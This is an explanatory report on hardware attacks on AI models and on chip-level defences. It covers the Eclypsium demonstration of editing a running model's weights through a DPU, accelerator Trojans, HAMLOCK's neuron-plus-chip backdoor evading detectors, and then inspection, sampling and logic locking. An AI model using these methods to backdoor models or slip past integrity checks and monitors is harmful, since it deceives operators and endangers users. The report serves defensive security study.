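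One changed bit can severely damage a model because of how computers store weights. They record each weight as a number between 1 and 2, multiplied by 2 raised to a power called the exponent. In a common 16-bit format, changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, which can swamp the rest of the calculation. Osborne reports that an attack called GPUHammer cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by changing a single bit. The attack exploits a weakness in genuine memory, not a Trojan. Even a brief test of the model would reveal damage this severe, and the operator could then reload a clean copy.

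Falsified records could hide any of the other effects. The iLOBleed implant faked firmware upgrades, and the TEE.fail attack forged attestation reports. Many AI servers have a data processing unit (DPU), a small computer that handles networking, encryption and some security tasks for the main processor. Nvidia's threat monitor, DOCA Argus, runs on its BlueField DPUs and analyses memory while AI programs run. Because the DPU is a separate computer, an intruder in the server's operating system can't easily switch the monitor off, but one who controls the DPU may be able to alter what it reports. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this with Argus.

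### The Eclypsium and Nvidia demonstration

On 29 October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration, made with Nvidia, of how an attacker could change a model's answers through the server that runs it. Kalaycı (2026) explains in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, a Turkish summary of CNN's coverage, that the attacker needs access to the DPU or the BMC and that certain protections must be off. An attacker with access to the DPU can read and change code and data in the server's memory.

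The team remotely altered the weights of a model on an Nvidia platform. The Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) says the model then gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another test, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. The attack took less than a minute, and users would not have noticed it. Kalaycı calls the increase in the invasion estimate significant, but neither article gives the figures or reports whether the model's other answers changed. This makes it hard to judge how precisely the team could control the model.

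Operators commonly check a model's file before loading it, but this attack changes the copy in memory afterwards, so the file on disk still matches its approved digital fingerprint. Eclypsium's report calls the difference between the two copies an "integrity gap" (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026).

Eclypsium's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), describes the compromise as invisible to traditional security controls. This is plausible because ordinary security software monitors programs and files on the main processor, while a DPU can write to memory without running a program on that processor.

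The report also warns that a small change could subtly bias a model towards writing insecure code, for instance by weakening the checks that confirm a website's identity (quoted in Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*). Geller says the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, so an attacker may not need the DPU.

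Eclypsium has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a platform that protects AI servers, GPUs and BMCs. Eclypsium (2025) also announced that it had joined Nvidia's programme for start-ups. However, Kalaycı reports that two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible.

Nvidia, though a partner in the work, played down the danger. Its spokesperson told reporters that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protection blocks this route. This protection is probably the IOMMU, which limits which memory each device can reach. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), which covers a different attack, notes that the default BIOS settings leave the IOMMU off. The attack is therefore realistic on a server that nobody has configured carefully, though a large cloud company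 is more likely to have turned the protection on.

The attacker also has to take control of the DPU. The talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit* demonstrates one way. Lyakhov, an Eclypsium researcher, bypassed the check that lets only approved software start on an Nvidia BlueField 3, installed malware that loads before the DPU's operating system, and attacked the host server's memory from there.

An operator could check for this kind of tampering by regularly comparing the weights in memory with the approved file. The comparison would have to run somewhere the attacker doesn't control, and an attacker who knew the schedule could restore the original weights before each check. Asking the model a fixed set of questions could also reveal the tampering, but only if it had changed the model's answer to at least one of them.

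In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) tested a different detector on a software version of the attack, in which a malicious Python module rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory. They argue that security tools focused on the main processor miss such attacks. The detector, which their company Stealthium sells, linked each GPU operation to the code that launched it. It might miss a DPU that writes to memory directly, because that need not involve a GPU operation. Stealthium is also researching ways to detect changes to the weights themselves.

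### A Trojan for a model that does not exist yet

Eclypsium's team attacked a model that was already running. To build the same effect into a chip, an attacker has to finish the Trojan before the chip goes into production, usually long before anyone has trained the model it will run. The attacker therefore can't know which weights to change or even how they will be arranged in the model.

A general backdoor avoids this problem. The malicious processor of 2008 and the A2 Trojan gave a program control of the machine whatever else was running, so an attacker could later edit any model on it. But the weights in memory would then differ from those in the approved file.

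In *Evil from Within* (2024), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues kept the whole change inside the chip by leaving their Trojan's table of replacement weights blank at first. They added the Trojan to a commercial Xilinx design for a machine-learning accelerator, a chip or circuit block that specialises in running AI models. An accelerator can't hold a whole model at once, so the weights pass through it in pieces. The Trojan stores its replacement weights in the small table and has circuitry to recognise when to use them.

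Once the chip is in use, the attacker obtains a copy of the model and calculates the smallest set of weight changes that creates a backdoor. The attacker then loads these changes into the table, for instance through a software update or during a car's routine inspection. The Trojan replaces the chosen weights whenever that model runs and leaves other models unchanged.

In one experiment, a hardware Trojan replaced 30 weights in a model that reads traffic signs. The model then mistook a stop sign for a right-of-way sign when the image contained a pattern covering 6.25% of its area. The Trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and did not slow it down. Checking the model's file would not reveal the attack, because the file never changes.

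The attacker, though, has to alter the design and later reach a device that contains the chip. Warnecke and colleagues consider this within reach of governments and multinational companies. They also argue that if the designer or a supplier added the Trojan, there would be no golden reference, and reverse-engineering the circuit would be the only workable check.

### HAMLOCK: half in the model, half in the chip

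In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) further reduced the tampered hardware needed by moving most of the attack into the model. They assume that a customer sends a model to an outside manufacturer, which supplies a specialised chip for a device such as a car or a sensor. The customer has either downloaded a model that the attacker had already altered or trained a clean one that the manufacturer then alters. The study does not cover GPUs or ordinary processors.

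In the simplest case, the manufacturer designs the chip for one known model, so the timing problem disappears. For chips that will run many models, the researchers propose adding Trojans to a few of the chip's calculating units in advance. The manufacturer's software that prepares models for the chip would later assign the altered parts of each model to those units, so the attacker must control that software too.

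The attack alters between one and three of the model's neurons, the small units that each combine some inputs into one number. A neuron computes

a = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the input, w is the neuron's weights, b is a constant and σ is a simple function that never decreases as its input grows. In the one-neuron version, the attacker sets the weights to zero everywhere except over a square of three by three pixels. The neuron then produces an unusually high number only when a chosen pattern fills that square. The rest of the model classifies the image correctly anyway. A circuit in the chip notices the high number by reading its sign or exponent, and a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer above all the others.

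The study tested this on four standard sets of images:

| Images | Success, one neuron | Success, three neurons | Largest loss of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100% | 100% | 0.4 points |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 100% | 96.8–97.0% | 1.0 point |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 100% | 93.6–96.0% | 1.8 points |
| A thousand categories (ImageNet) | 100% | 93.0–97.0% | 2.8 points |

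Without the altered chip, the pattern produced the attacker's answer at most 0.6% of the time.

The researchers then tried established defences against backdoored models. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which look for signs of a backdoor in the model, detected nothing. IBD-PSC and TED, which look for suspicious inputs, scored between 0.47 and 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Retraining the model or removing little-used neurons left the one-neuron attack at 100% and the three-neuron attack at 89.5% or higher.

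These results are limited evidence that HAMLOCK is stealthy. Neural Cleanse and MNTD also missed DFBA, an ordinary backdoor that the team used for comparison. STRIP and BBCal did little better than guessing on either attack. Only IBD-PSC and TED detected DFBA much better than HAMLOCK, scoring 0.89 or more on DFBA. But the team ran those two tools on the model without the altered chip. In that setup the model classifies every triggered image correctly, so there were no wrong answers to detect. The experiment therefore shows that inspecting the model alone is not enough, but not whether a good test of the model and chip together would detect the attack.

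The hardware claims are also partly untested. Design software for a 45-nanometre process estimated that the Trojans would add at most 0.1% to the chip's area. Most versions added less than 0.05% to its power use, but on one compact design the increase was 1.14% with one neuron and 3.4% with three. Nobody manufactured the chip, and the researchers ran no hardware tests for Trojans because they judged such tests impractical.

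A customer could also run the same inputs on the chip and on an unrelated computer, then compare the answers. This would expose HAMLOCK as soon as the inputs included a triggered image, and would also work against Warnecke's Trojan. A customer who rechecked a random 1% of inputs would have a 1% chance of catching an attacker who used the trigger once and a 63% chance of catching one who used it 100 times. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, HAMLOCK co-author Swarup Bhunia also proposes inspecting the manufactured silicon and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

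### From image classifiers to large language models

Bhunia expects HAMLOCK's trigger to work with language models running on specialised chips, and says the group is developing such attacks. This is still a prediction, and several differences make the task harder.

A language model would be harder to attack this way than an image classifier. An image classifier gives one answer from a fixed list, so raising a single score decides the result. A language model builds its answer from many short pieces of text, choosing each from a list of many thousands. Raising one score would change a single word. That could matter if the word were "yes" or "no", but false medical advice that sounds natural needs a consistent change across many words. The trigger would also be harder for the hardware to recognise, because a phrase can appear anywhere in a prompt, while HAMLOCK's pattern occupied a fixed square.

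The models also differ enormously in size. Warnecke and colleagues' 30 weights were 0.069% of their model, which implies a total of only about 43,000. Stojaczyk and Tinoco's software attack used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a known method for changing a particular fact in a language model. It replaces one table of weights, W, with

W′ = W + uvᵀ

where u and v are lists of numbers, and uvᵀ is the table made by multiplying every number in u by every number in v. If W has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, the edit can change all 67 million of its weights. Even the two lists contain 20,480 numbers, nearly 700 times as many as the accelerator Trojan had to store. A chip could hold them, but the extra memory would give an inspector more to find.

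Large language models usually run across many chips, using software the operator may choose and update, so an attacker at the foundry would have to predict which chip will handle the relevant calculation or put the Trojan in all of them. HAMLOCK's circuits read numbers in a 32-bit format, whereas AI servers often use shorter formats with smaller exponents. An attacker could redesign the circuits, but would have to guess the format years ahead. Retraining the model could also make the values stored in a programmable Trojan useless.

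Eclypsium's demonstration avoids most of these obstacles because the attacker can see the finished model and edit it in memory. It is therefore much better evidence than HAMLOCK that compromised hardware can change a chatbot's answers, although it did not involve a Trojan in the silicon or a dishonest chip factory.

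## Can a finished chip be checked for a backdoor?

The cheapest way to check a finished chip is to feed it inputs and compare its outputs with those the design should give. Manufacturers already do this to find defects. Whether it also finds a Trojan depends mostly on the length of the trigger. If the trigger is one exact value of b bits and the tester tries values at random, finding it takes 2ᵇ tries on average. At a billion tries a second, that is about 4 seconds for a 32-bit trigger and 585 years for a 64-bit one.

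Extra equipment helps little. Testing 1,000 identical chips side by side would cut the 585 years to about seven months, but an attacker could cancel that gain by making the trigger ten bits longer. A billion tries a second is also optimistic, because a try that involves running even a short program takes many clock cycles. After setting off the trigger, the tester also has to do something that reveals the payload. If the payload overrides a refusal to read memory, for example, nothing unusual will happen until the tester attempts a forbidden read.

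Manufacturers can also check a chip with its built-in test circuitry. A common form is the scan chain, which links the registers together so that a tester can load a pattern of bits, let the logic run and read the result. *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a 2024 post on hardware engineer Andrew Huang's blog bunniestudios, rates scan chains as good at finding manufacturing faults but poor at finding sabotage. Manufacturers keep the test patterns secret, so buyers can rarely run the test themselves. A Trojan could also include logic that detects a scan and outputs the expected results until the scan ends.

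Functional tests are still worth running, since they cost little and can expose a Trojan that has no trigger.

### Power and timing fingerprints

Even a dormant Trojan draws a little current while it monitors for its trigger and slightly slows the signals on the wires it is attached to. A tester can therefore run a fixed program, record the chip's power draw or the time signals take along chosen paths, and compare the recording with one from a golden reference.

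The golden reference is hard to get. If someone changed the layout file, every chip made from it contains the Trojan, so comparing those chips with each other won't reveal it. The surest way to establish that a chip is clean is to take it apart, after which it can't be measured. A laboratory can instead measure a few chips before taking them apart, and keep the recordings if the chips turn out to be clean. Those recordings are a reference only for that model of chip, running the same program and measured with the same instruments.

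The other difficulty is that no two chips are exactly alike. Tiny differences in the size and doping of transistors make one chip draw more power than its neighbour on the same wafer. Repeating a measurement averages out noise in the instruments but does not remove this difference. If the power draw of clean chips typically differs from the average by 5% and a Trojan adds 0.1%, the altered chip would sit well inside the normal range, and an alarm sensitive enough to catch it would also go off for about half the clean ones. This variation would hide a change like the A2 Trojan.

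Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, tested a method meant to be fast enough to check every incoming chip. The Cornell team recorded the power draw of a small Atmel microcontroller while it encrypted data. A part like this might manage a drone's sensors and motor safety. The team trained a neural network on 1,600 recordings of the clean device and used another 400 to set the alarm level. The training recordings included no attacks, which is realistic because a buyer doesn't know what an attacker has done. They then recorded the device with four kinds of tampering, together and one at a time.

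| Tampering | Recordings flagged at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| Extra computation after a particular input | 100% | 100% |
| Delay after each encryption | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One bit flipped in the encrypted output | 52.6% | 70.1% |
| Hidden command that reveals a secret | 0% | 0% |

The hidden command scored zero because nobody issued it while the equipment was recording. The researchers included it to show that the method covers only what the chip does during the test, so it can miss a dormant backdoor, which is what a buyer most wants to find.

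The headline figure of 93.2% is weaker evidence about hardware Trojans than it looks. All the tampering was in firmware, so the silicon never changed. Every recording came from one device in one session, so the study didn't test the technique against normal variation between chips, which is its main obstacle. The detector also flagged none of the hidden-command recordings, although random guessing should have flagged about 1% of them, or 5% at the looser setting. Its summary score for that case is 0, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, so it rated all those recordings as more normal than the clean ones. Unless this is a reporting error, the detector was partly responding to something other than tampering, perhaps a drift in the equipment.

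Thummala and colleagues acknowledge that they need more devices and sessions, and they propose the method only as a filter between basic tests and a forensic laboratory. It could be useful in that role, but a 1% false-alarm rate on a delivery of 10,000 good chips would still send 100 of them to the laboratory, where each would take days or weeks to examine.

### Comparing the silicon with the layout file

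An inspector who has the layout file can check a chip without a golden chip, by photographing the silicon and comparing each gate with the layout. A scanning electron microscope (SEM) gives enough detail for this, but it images only surfaces. The laboratory therefore has to strip away whatever covers the layer it wants to see, which destroys the chip.

Imaging is also slow. The University of Florida lecture *Trojan Scanner* (2021), on a method that compares a suspect chip with a golden one, gives imaging times for a chip 1.5 millimetres square, made on an old 130-nanometre process. At the closest magnification and slowest scan listed, imaging the whole chip takes about two days at low resolution and almost 31 days at high resolution.

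The best public test of this kind of inspection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023). One of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed four chips during a doctorate and had them manufactured on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. (A smaller number means a more recent process with finer features.) The team couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so Moos simulated them by making ten changes to each chip's design files, at random positions. Removing a gate from the file made the real chip appear to have an extra one, and changing a gate's type made the real gate look like a substitute.

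The other researchers then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. They milled each chip open from the back, etched away the silicon with a chemical, and took several thousand pictures of the lowest layer, where the gates are. Software stitched the pictures together and lined them up with the file. To find added gates, it searched for vias in places where the file had only filler. Vias are small vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots. To find replaced gates, the software compared each gate with a picture of another gate of the same type.

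| Process | Gates and filler cells | Added gates found | Replaced gates found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced gates on the 28-nanometre chip. There were also 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for people to check by eye, and many were caused by dirt. *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Ruhr University Bochum's announcement, explains that a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of gates on the smallest chip, and suggests that a clean room and a microscope built for photographing chips would improve the results.

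Altering the file instead of the chip was a fair shortcut, since the inspector sees the same mismatch either way. The test was harder than real life in one respect, because a Trojan with a digital trigger would add dozens of gates, and an inspector needs to notice only one of them. But the test used random changes, which are easier to find than changes an attacker has chosen to be hard to see.

The chips were also tiny. The 28-nanometre one had just under a square millimetre of circuitry to photograph. At the same speed, one microscope would take more than two and a half years to photograph a processor of 600 square millimetres. Puschner and colleagues say the method scales to large chips. This is probably true of the software, whose comparison took only two to five hours per chip, but photographing the chip is the bottleneck.

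### Gates that look the same

The three misses could have happened because the pictures were too poor, in which case a better microscope would help, or because some gates really look alike at that scale. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, the March 2026 follow-up by Dorschel and colleagues, used the same pictures to find out which.

Its method uses only the positions of the vias in each picture. For each type of gate, the researchers lined up 50 copies and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. They then compared different gate types of the same width, since an attacker can swap only those. The similarity score is the share of vias that match, so two gates with 16 vias in total, 12 of which match, score 0.75.

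On the original challenge, the new method found all 24 replaced gates, including the three the first team missed. False alarms about replaced gates fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre one, where the software mistook bright blemishes for vias. The follow-up was not a blind test, because three of the original researchers, including Moos, took part.

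That success depended on the particular changes in the 2023 challenge, which were random and did not involve the pairs of gate types that are hardest to tell apart. A competent attacker would choose those pairs deliberately. Dorschel and colleagues compared every eligible pair and found some with different functions but identical via patterns. There were five such pairs on the 28-nanometre process, one at 40 nanometres and one at 90. The 65-nanometre process had none, though its closest pair had a similarity score of 0.97. Most of the look-alikes have opposite functions, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which turns 1 into 0.

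The average similarity between gate types was also higher at 28 nanometres (0.5, against 0.35 to 0.37 on the older processes). The researchers expect this trend to continue on newer processes, which would make server processors harder to check, but they tested only one process at 28 nanometres and nothing finer.

To show what an attacker could do with look-alike gates, the researchers subverted two layouts of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Three gate swaps in the 65-nanometre version and two in the 28-nanometre version made the circuit that checks a program's privileges always give a positive result. Any program on such a processor could read the operating system's secrets. The researchers did not manufacture either design, but they could still judge how the gates would look because the 2023 pictures already included nearly all the gate types involved.

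The 28-nanometre version is the more convincing of the two. On the 65-nanometre process, the researchers' own detector missed about half of the swaps in two of the ten most similar pairs and roughly a fifth or fewer in the other eight. If the detector had an even chance of missing each swap, it would miss all three only one time in eight, although an inspector might overlook the real alarm among 5,000 false ones. Neither version has a trigger, so a functional test that attempted a forbidden action would expose both immediately. A version with a trigger would need many more swaps.

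The proposed defence is for the chip company to tell its design software, before the layout is final, not to use any gate that has a look-alike. An attacker could still insert a banned gate, but it would replace something that looks different, and the inspector could see the change. On the 28-nanometre Ibex design, the ban covered nine types of gate, increased area by 0.013% and power use by 0.022%, and reduced speed by 0.047%. Someone has to compare the gates only once for each library, which took about a day on a laptop and two to four hours of a person's time. Dorschel and colleagues also ask foundries to give every gate a distinct via pattern in future libraries.

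This looks like very good value for a company that intends to inspect its chips. It doesn't help with chips already on sale, and it closes only one gap in inspection. Pictures of the lowest layer don't show the wiring above it, and detecting a change in doping requires the slower, more specialised imaging that Sugawara's team used.

### How many chips to destroy

The chips that a laboratory photographs this way never go into service, so the owner has to judge the rest from a sample. If a fraction f of a large batch has a Trojan, a randomly chosen chip is clean with probability 1 − f, and n chosen chips are all clean with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives the sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip:

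n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

If 1% of the chips are altered, the owner has to destroy 299. If 0.1% are altered, the number is 2,995.

Sampling an altered chip doesn't help if the inspector misses the Trojan. If the inspector recognises an altered chip with probability d, f × d replaces f in the formula.

| Share of chips altered | Inspector never misses | Inspector finds 90% | Inspector finds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
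| 1% | 299 | 332 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,328 | 5,990 |

The last column corresponds to the 2023 result for a single replaced gate at 28 nanometres. A Trojan made of two such gates would give the inspector two chances to detect it, raising d to 75% if the chances are independent. The table also assumes that a miss on one chip is unrelated to a miss on the next, which is reasonable when dust causes the misses. But if the inspector misses a Trojan because two gates look identical, they will miss it on every chip, however many they sample.

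These numbers are discouraging for expensive hardware. If each chip cost $30,000, destroying 299 would cost about $9 million. Photographing 299 chips as small as the 28-nanometre one, at 36 hours each, would take one microscope 15 months. Even if all 299 were clean, the owner could be fairly confident only that less than 1% of the batch was altered, so a data centre with 10,000 chips could still contain dozens of bad ones.

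Sampling is much more useful against the attack that most of the foundry research describes, a change to the layout file or to a mask. In that case f is 100%, and inspecting one chip is enough if the inspector can see the change. The value of f is low when an attacker alters a few wafers or swaps finished chips during packaging or delivery. The buyer therefore has to choose the sample from its own delivery, because a dishonest supplier would hand over clean chips.

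### Looking inside without destroying the chip

An ordinary X-ray machine can show the size of a die and the wires that connect it to its package. That could reveal an extra die, but silicon is nearly transparent to these X-rays, so they show little of the transistor pattern, according to Huang (2023) in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*.

X-ray ptychography can show a chip's transistors. A computer reconstructs the chip in three dimensions from the way the chip scatters an X-ray beam. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* reports that researchers reached a resolution of 4 nanometres in 2024, fine enough for modern circuits, compared with about 15 in earlier work. They used the Swiss Light Source, according to Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. It is a particle accelerator the size of a large building, and few places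 in the world have one.

The technique is also extremely slow. Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* reports that the record image took 40 hours of data collection, which better X-ray beams could in theory cut to one. That image covered only a tiny part of a chip. According to Huang's 2024 post, ptychography takes about three hours to image 20 cubic microns. At that rate, a square millimetre of circuitry ten microns deep would take some 170 years, and a 40-fold improvement would still leave more than four. For now, ptychography suits an investigator who already suspects one small area. The chip also has to travel to the accelerator and back, which gives couriers a chance to tamper with it.

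Huang's own method is far cheaper but shows far less. Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of roughly 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. Ordinary camera sensors can just about detect that light without the filter that normally blocks it. A user can therefore shine an infrared lamp on the back of a chip already soldered to its board and photograph the lowest metal layer through the silicon. By 2024 Huang had built a machine that photographs a whole chip in minutes.

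The wavelength of the light limits the detail to about a micron. That is enough to count individual gates on a 130-nanometre chip. On a 22-nanometre chip, where a gate may cover only a few pixels, bunniestudios estimates that the method can rule out anything larger than a couple of dozen extra one-bit storage cells. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* explains that memory blocks are much bigger and easy to count, so a buyer with the design can check for hidden ones. The method cannot show the upper layers of wiring, or any of the chip if something covers its back, as the metal lid on many server processors does.

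Huang suggests combining infrared imaging with a scan chain, and doesn't claim that imaging alone can find a small Trojan. The scan tests the logic in small clusters. A Trojan needs extra gates to fake the right answers during the scan, and infrared imaging limits how many extra gates can go unnoticed. If the test is complicated enough, the circuit needed to fake it becomes too big to hide. The two look-alike swaps in the 28-nanometre Ibex layout add no gates and would be invisible in infrared, but a scan should catch them, because an inverted gate gives wrong answers.

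This division of labour is clever but still a proposal. Huang calls the result probabilistic and has not yet found a way to prove how much logic an attacker could hide from a given scan. The method also needs chip companies to polish the backs of their chips and share their test patterns. Huang has since helped create a chip that meets some of these conditions. *Baochip-1x*, from bunniestudios, describes the chip as mostly open, made on a 22-nanometre process and designed to be compatible with infrared inspection.

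Changes in doping would escape infrared and X-ray imaging alike, according to Huang.

### Why publishing the design is not enough

Huang, who helped build an open-source laptop and has edited chip masks, argues in bunniestudios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* that open hardware, whose designs anyone can read, will not solve the trust problem. Some engineers hope it will, as open-source software partly has.

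When experts have reviewed a program, they can publish its hash, a digital fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Any user can calculate the hash of their own copy just before running it, and a match means they have the version the experts approved. The user can therefore rely on the experts' review without having any expertise or trusting whoever delivered the file.

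Chips have no equivalent of the hash used to verify a software file. Even if a company published every mask for a processor with billions of transistors, and experts declared the design flawless, a buyer would have no practical way to confirm that the chip matched the design. The methods that could confirm it destroy the chip or require a particle accelerator. Even a chip that passed inspection in a laboratory could be swapped on the way to its owner. Huang points out that an attacker can buy a product, tamper with it and return it to the shop for resale. Labels don't help either, because chips sold under the same label can differ. When Huang dissolved the plastic from a set of memory cards of the same brand and capacity, the chips inside varied widely.

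Huang's conclusion that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware" is close to right for the individual chip in a buyer's hands, but goes too far for a batch. Puschner and colleagues could look for changes only because they had the layout files, and the owner of a commercial server processor normally has nothing to compare it with. If the layout were public, any laboratory could buy a few chips and check them without asking the manufacturer, which would catch a change in the layout file or the masks. Huang similarly argues in a later paper that infrared inspection works best when the design is open.

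Huang's answer is to build simpler devices. In the blog post, he proposes a handheld device for private messages and passwords, with a keyboard that the user can hold up to the light and a screen whose transistors are visible under a cheap microscope. Its processor would run on an FPGA. Each user could place the logic differently, so a saboteur at the factory would not know which part of the silicon to alter. But FPGAs cost more than dedicated chips, and this one would be far too slow to do a server's work. A data centre could use this approach only for the small chips that hold its keys, which are also the chips for which Huang expects infrared inspection to be most useful.

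## Can design limit the harm a dishonest foundry can do?

A chip company that can't inspect every chip it receives can prepare for tampering before it sends out the layout file. It can hide part of the design from the foundry, make the chip useless without a secret key, or fill the empty spaces where an attacker would add gates. These three defences assume honest designers, since a dishonest one knows the hidden wiring and the key. The company can also accept that some chips may be bad and build a system that catches their errors.

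### Splitting the work between two factories

In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, which need the most advanced equipment. A second factory that the chip company trusts adds the upper layers, whose wires are coarser. The first foundry's staff see thousands of unconnected wires, so they find it harder to work out which gates check permissions or hold a key.

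The best-known attack exploits layout software's habit of placing connected gates close together to keep wires short. An attacker can guess that two unfinished wires ending near each other are meant to connect. Designers can respond by spreading related gates out or by leaving more of the wiring to the second factory, but longer wires take up space and slow the chip down.

The arrangement is also awkward to run because the second factory has to accept half-finished wafers and align its layers precisely with another company's. When chips fail, each factory can blame the other.

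### Locking the chip with a key

Logic locking adds gates to a design so that the chip works properly only when it holds the right key. A designer might put an XOR gate on a wire and connect the gate's other input to one bit of the key. The gate passes the signal unchanged if the bit is 0 and flips it if the bit is 1. The designer can add an inverter to make 1 the correct value. The foundry's staff can see the gates but not the key, because someone the company trusts loads it into protected memory after the chip is made.

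The technique was originally meant to stop foundries from selling unauthorised copies. It helps against Trojans because an attacker can't tell whether a wire carries a signal or its opposite. But it does little to stop someone who wants to force a single permission signal, because a guess will be right half the time.

Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, showed how to recover the key with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The attacker needs the locked netlist and a working chip, which anyone can buy once the product is on sale. The solver looks for an input x and two keys, k₁ and k₂, for which

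C(x, k₁) ≠ C(x, k₂)

where C is the output of the locked circuit. At least one of the two keys must be wrong. The attacker feeds x to the working chip, discards every key that would have given a different answer, and runs the search again. When the solver can find no such input, all the remaining keys make the circuit behave identically, so any of them will do.

One well-chosen input can rule out an enormous number of keys, so a long key alone is not enough protection. The attack unlocked 418 of 441 circuits (95%) across six locking schemes. According to *HOST 2015 Paper and Code Online*, a blog post from the same team, it often worked even when the locking gates added 50% to the circuit's area.

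Researchers then designed schemes in which each input eliminates very few keys. *Security analysis of Anti-SAT* (Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues) describes one that makes the attacker's effort grow exponentially with the number of key gates. *Double DIP* (Shen and Zhou, 2017) presents an improved attack that defeats another, SARLock. These schemes also have an inherent weakness, which is that a chip with the wrong key gives the right answer nearly all the time because few inputs can expose the error.

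The SAT attack may matter less for Trojans than for piracy. *TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that while the foundry is making the first chips, no working chip exists for its staff to test. But foundries often make the same chip for years, so an insider could buy one from a shop, recover the key and alter a later batch.

Bellemare also describes an attack in which someone with a finished chip could try to read the key as it travels from memory to the locking gates. Flashbots notes that locking reassures the chip's designer but not necessarily its user, who still has to trust whoever designed the chip and loaded the key.

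### Leaving no room for extra gates

An attacker can replace ordinary filler cells with working gates, so researchers have proposed filling the gaps with connected logic that fails a test if a piece is missing. But Trippel and colleagues report that filling a whole chip this way is infeasible because the logic needs its own wires and the wiring becomes too crowded. The newest defence they examined therefore fills the space around sensitive circuits first and leaves gaps near the edges.

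Their 2019 framework compares such defences by counting the ways an attacker could fit a known Trojan into a layout. It measures the size of each gap, its distance from the wires that matter for security, and how much of those wires' surface other components block. For a whole layout, the blockage score is

b = ⅔ × b_same + ⅓ × b_adjacent

because four of a wire's six sides face its own layer and two face the layers above and below. A gap and a wire count as one opportunity if the Trojan fits in the gap and part of the wire is exposed. If the Trojan has to keep pace with the chip's clock, the gap must also be close enough to the wire.

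Hardware Trojans vary greatly in the space they need. The analogue A2 Trojan needs 20 placement sites (the small slots into which layout software puts cells), its digital equivalent needs 1,444, and a Trojan that leaks an encryption key needs 2,553. A defence that rules out the largest may therefore not stop the smallest.

Trippel and colleagues tried 60 layouts of the OR1200 processor with different densities and timing settings. Packing cells into 90% of the area instead of 50% or 70% helped much more than changing the timing settings, though some large gaps remained. Targeted filling also reduced the number of opportunities to insert a backdoor in the processor, an encryption circuit and a signal-processing circuit, but did not close every gap. Even the effective defences left tens to thousands of opportunities. The team concludes that designers should crowd the sensitive wires as well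 as fill the empty space.

These counts help compare two layouts of the same chip, but they are not probabilities, and an attacker needs only one opportunity. The framework also covers only added gates, so a layout with a perfect score of zero could still be vulnerable to swapped cells or altered doping. Higher density can also make the intended speed nearly impossible to reach, because at 90% software may have too little room to adjust the circuit.

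### What TroLLoc achieved by combining locking and filling

Wang and colleagues used locking circuitry as the filler. Their software, TroLLoc, first locks the registers that hold secrets, then locks as many other gates as will fit. It favours signals that rarely change, since Trojans often use these as triggers, and signals that can tolerate extra delay. Each lock includes a storage cell for its key bit, which takes up more of the free space. An attacker who wants to use that space has to remove the lock without knowing what the original gate did.

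They tested TroLLoc on 12 small designs, mostly encryption circuits, in a 45-nanometre cell library. The layouts were 48% to 86% full originally and 94% to 99% full once protected. One version used XOR gates, and the other used multiplexers, which select one of two signals. They then tried to insert nine Trojans into two of the designs, using the same kind of late-correction tool as Perez and Pagliarini.

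| | Multiplexer version | XOR version |
|---|---|---|
| Average reduction in free space | 90.3% | 89.5% |
| Average increase in power use | 18.5% | 17.7% |
| Largest timing overrun, as a share of the clock cycle | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Trojans that became harder to insert | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
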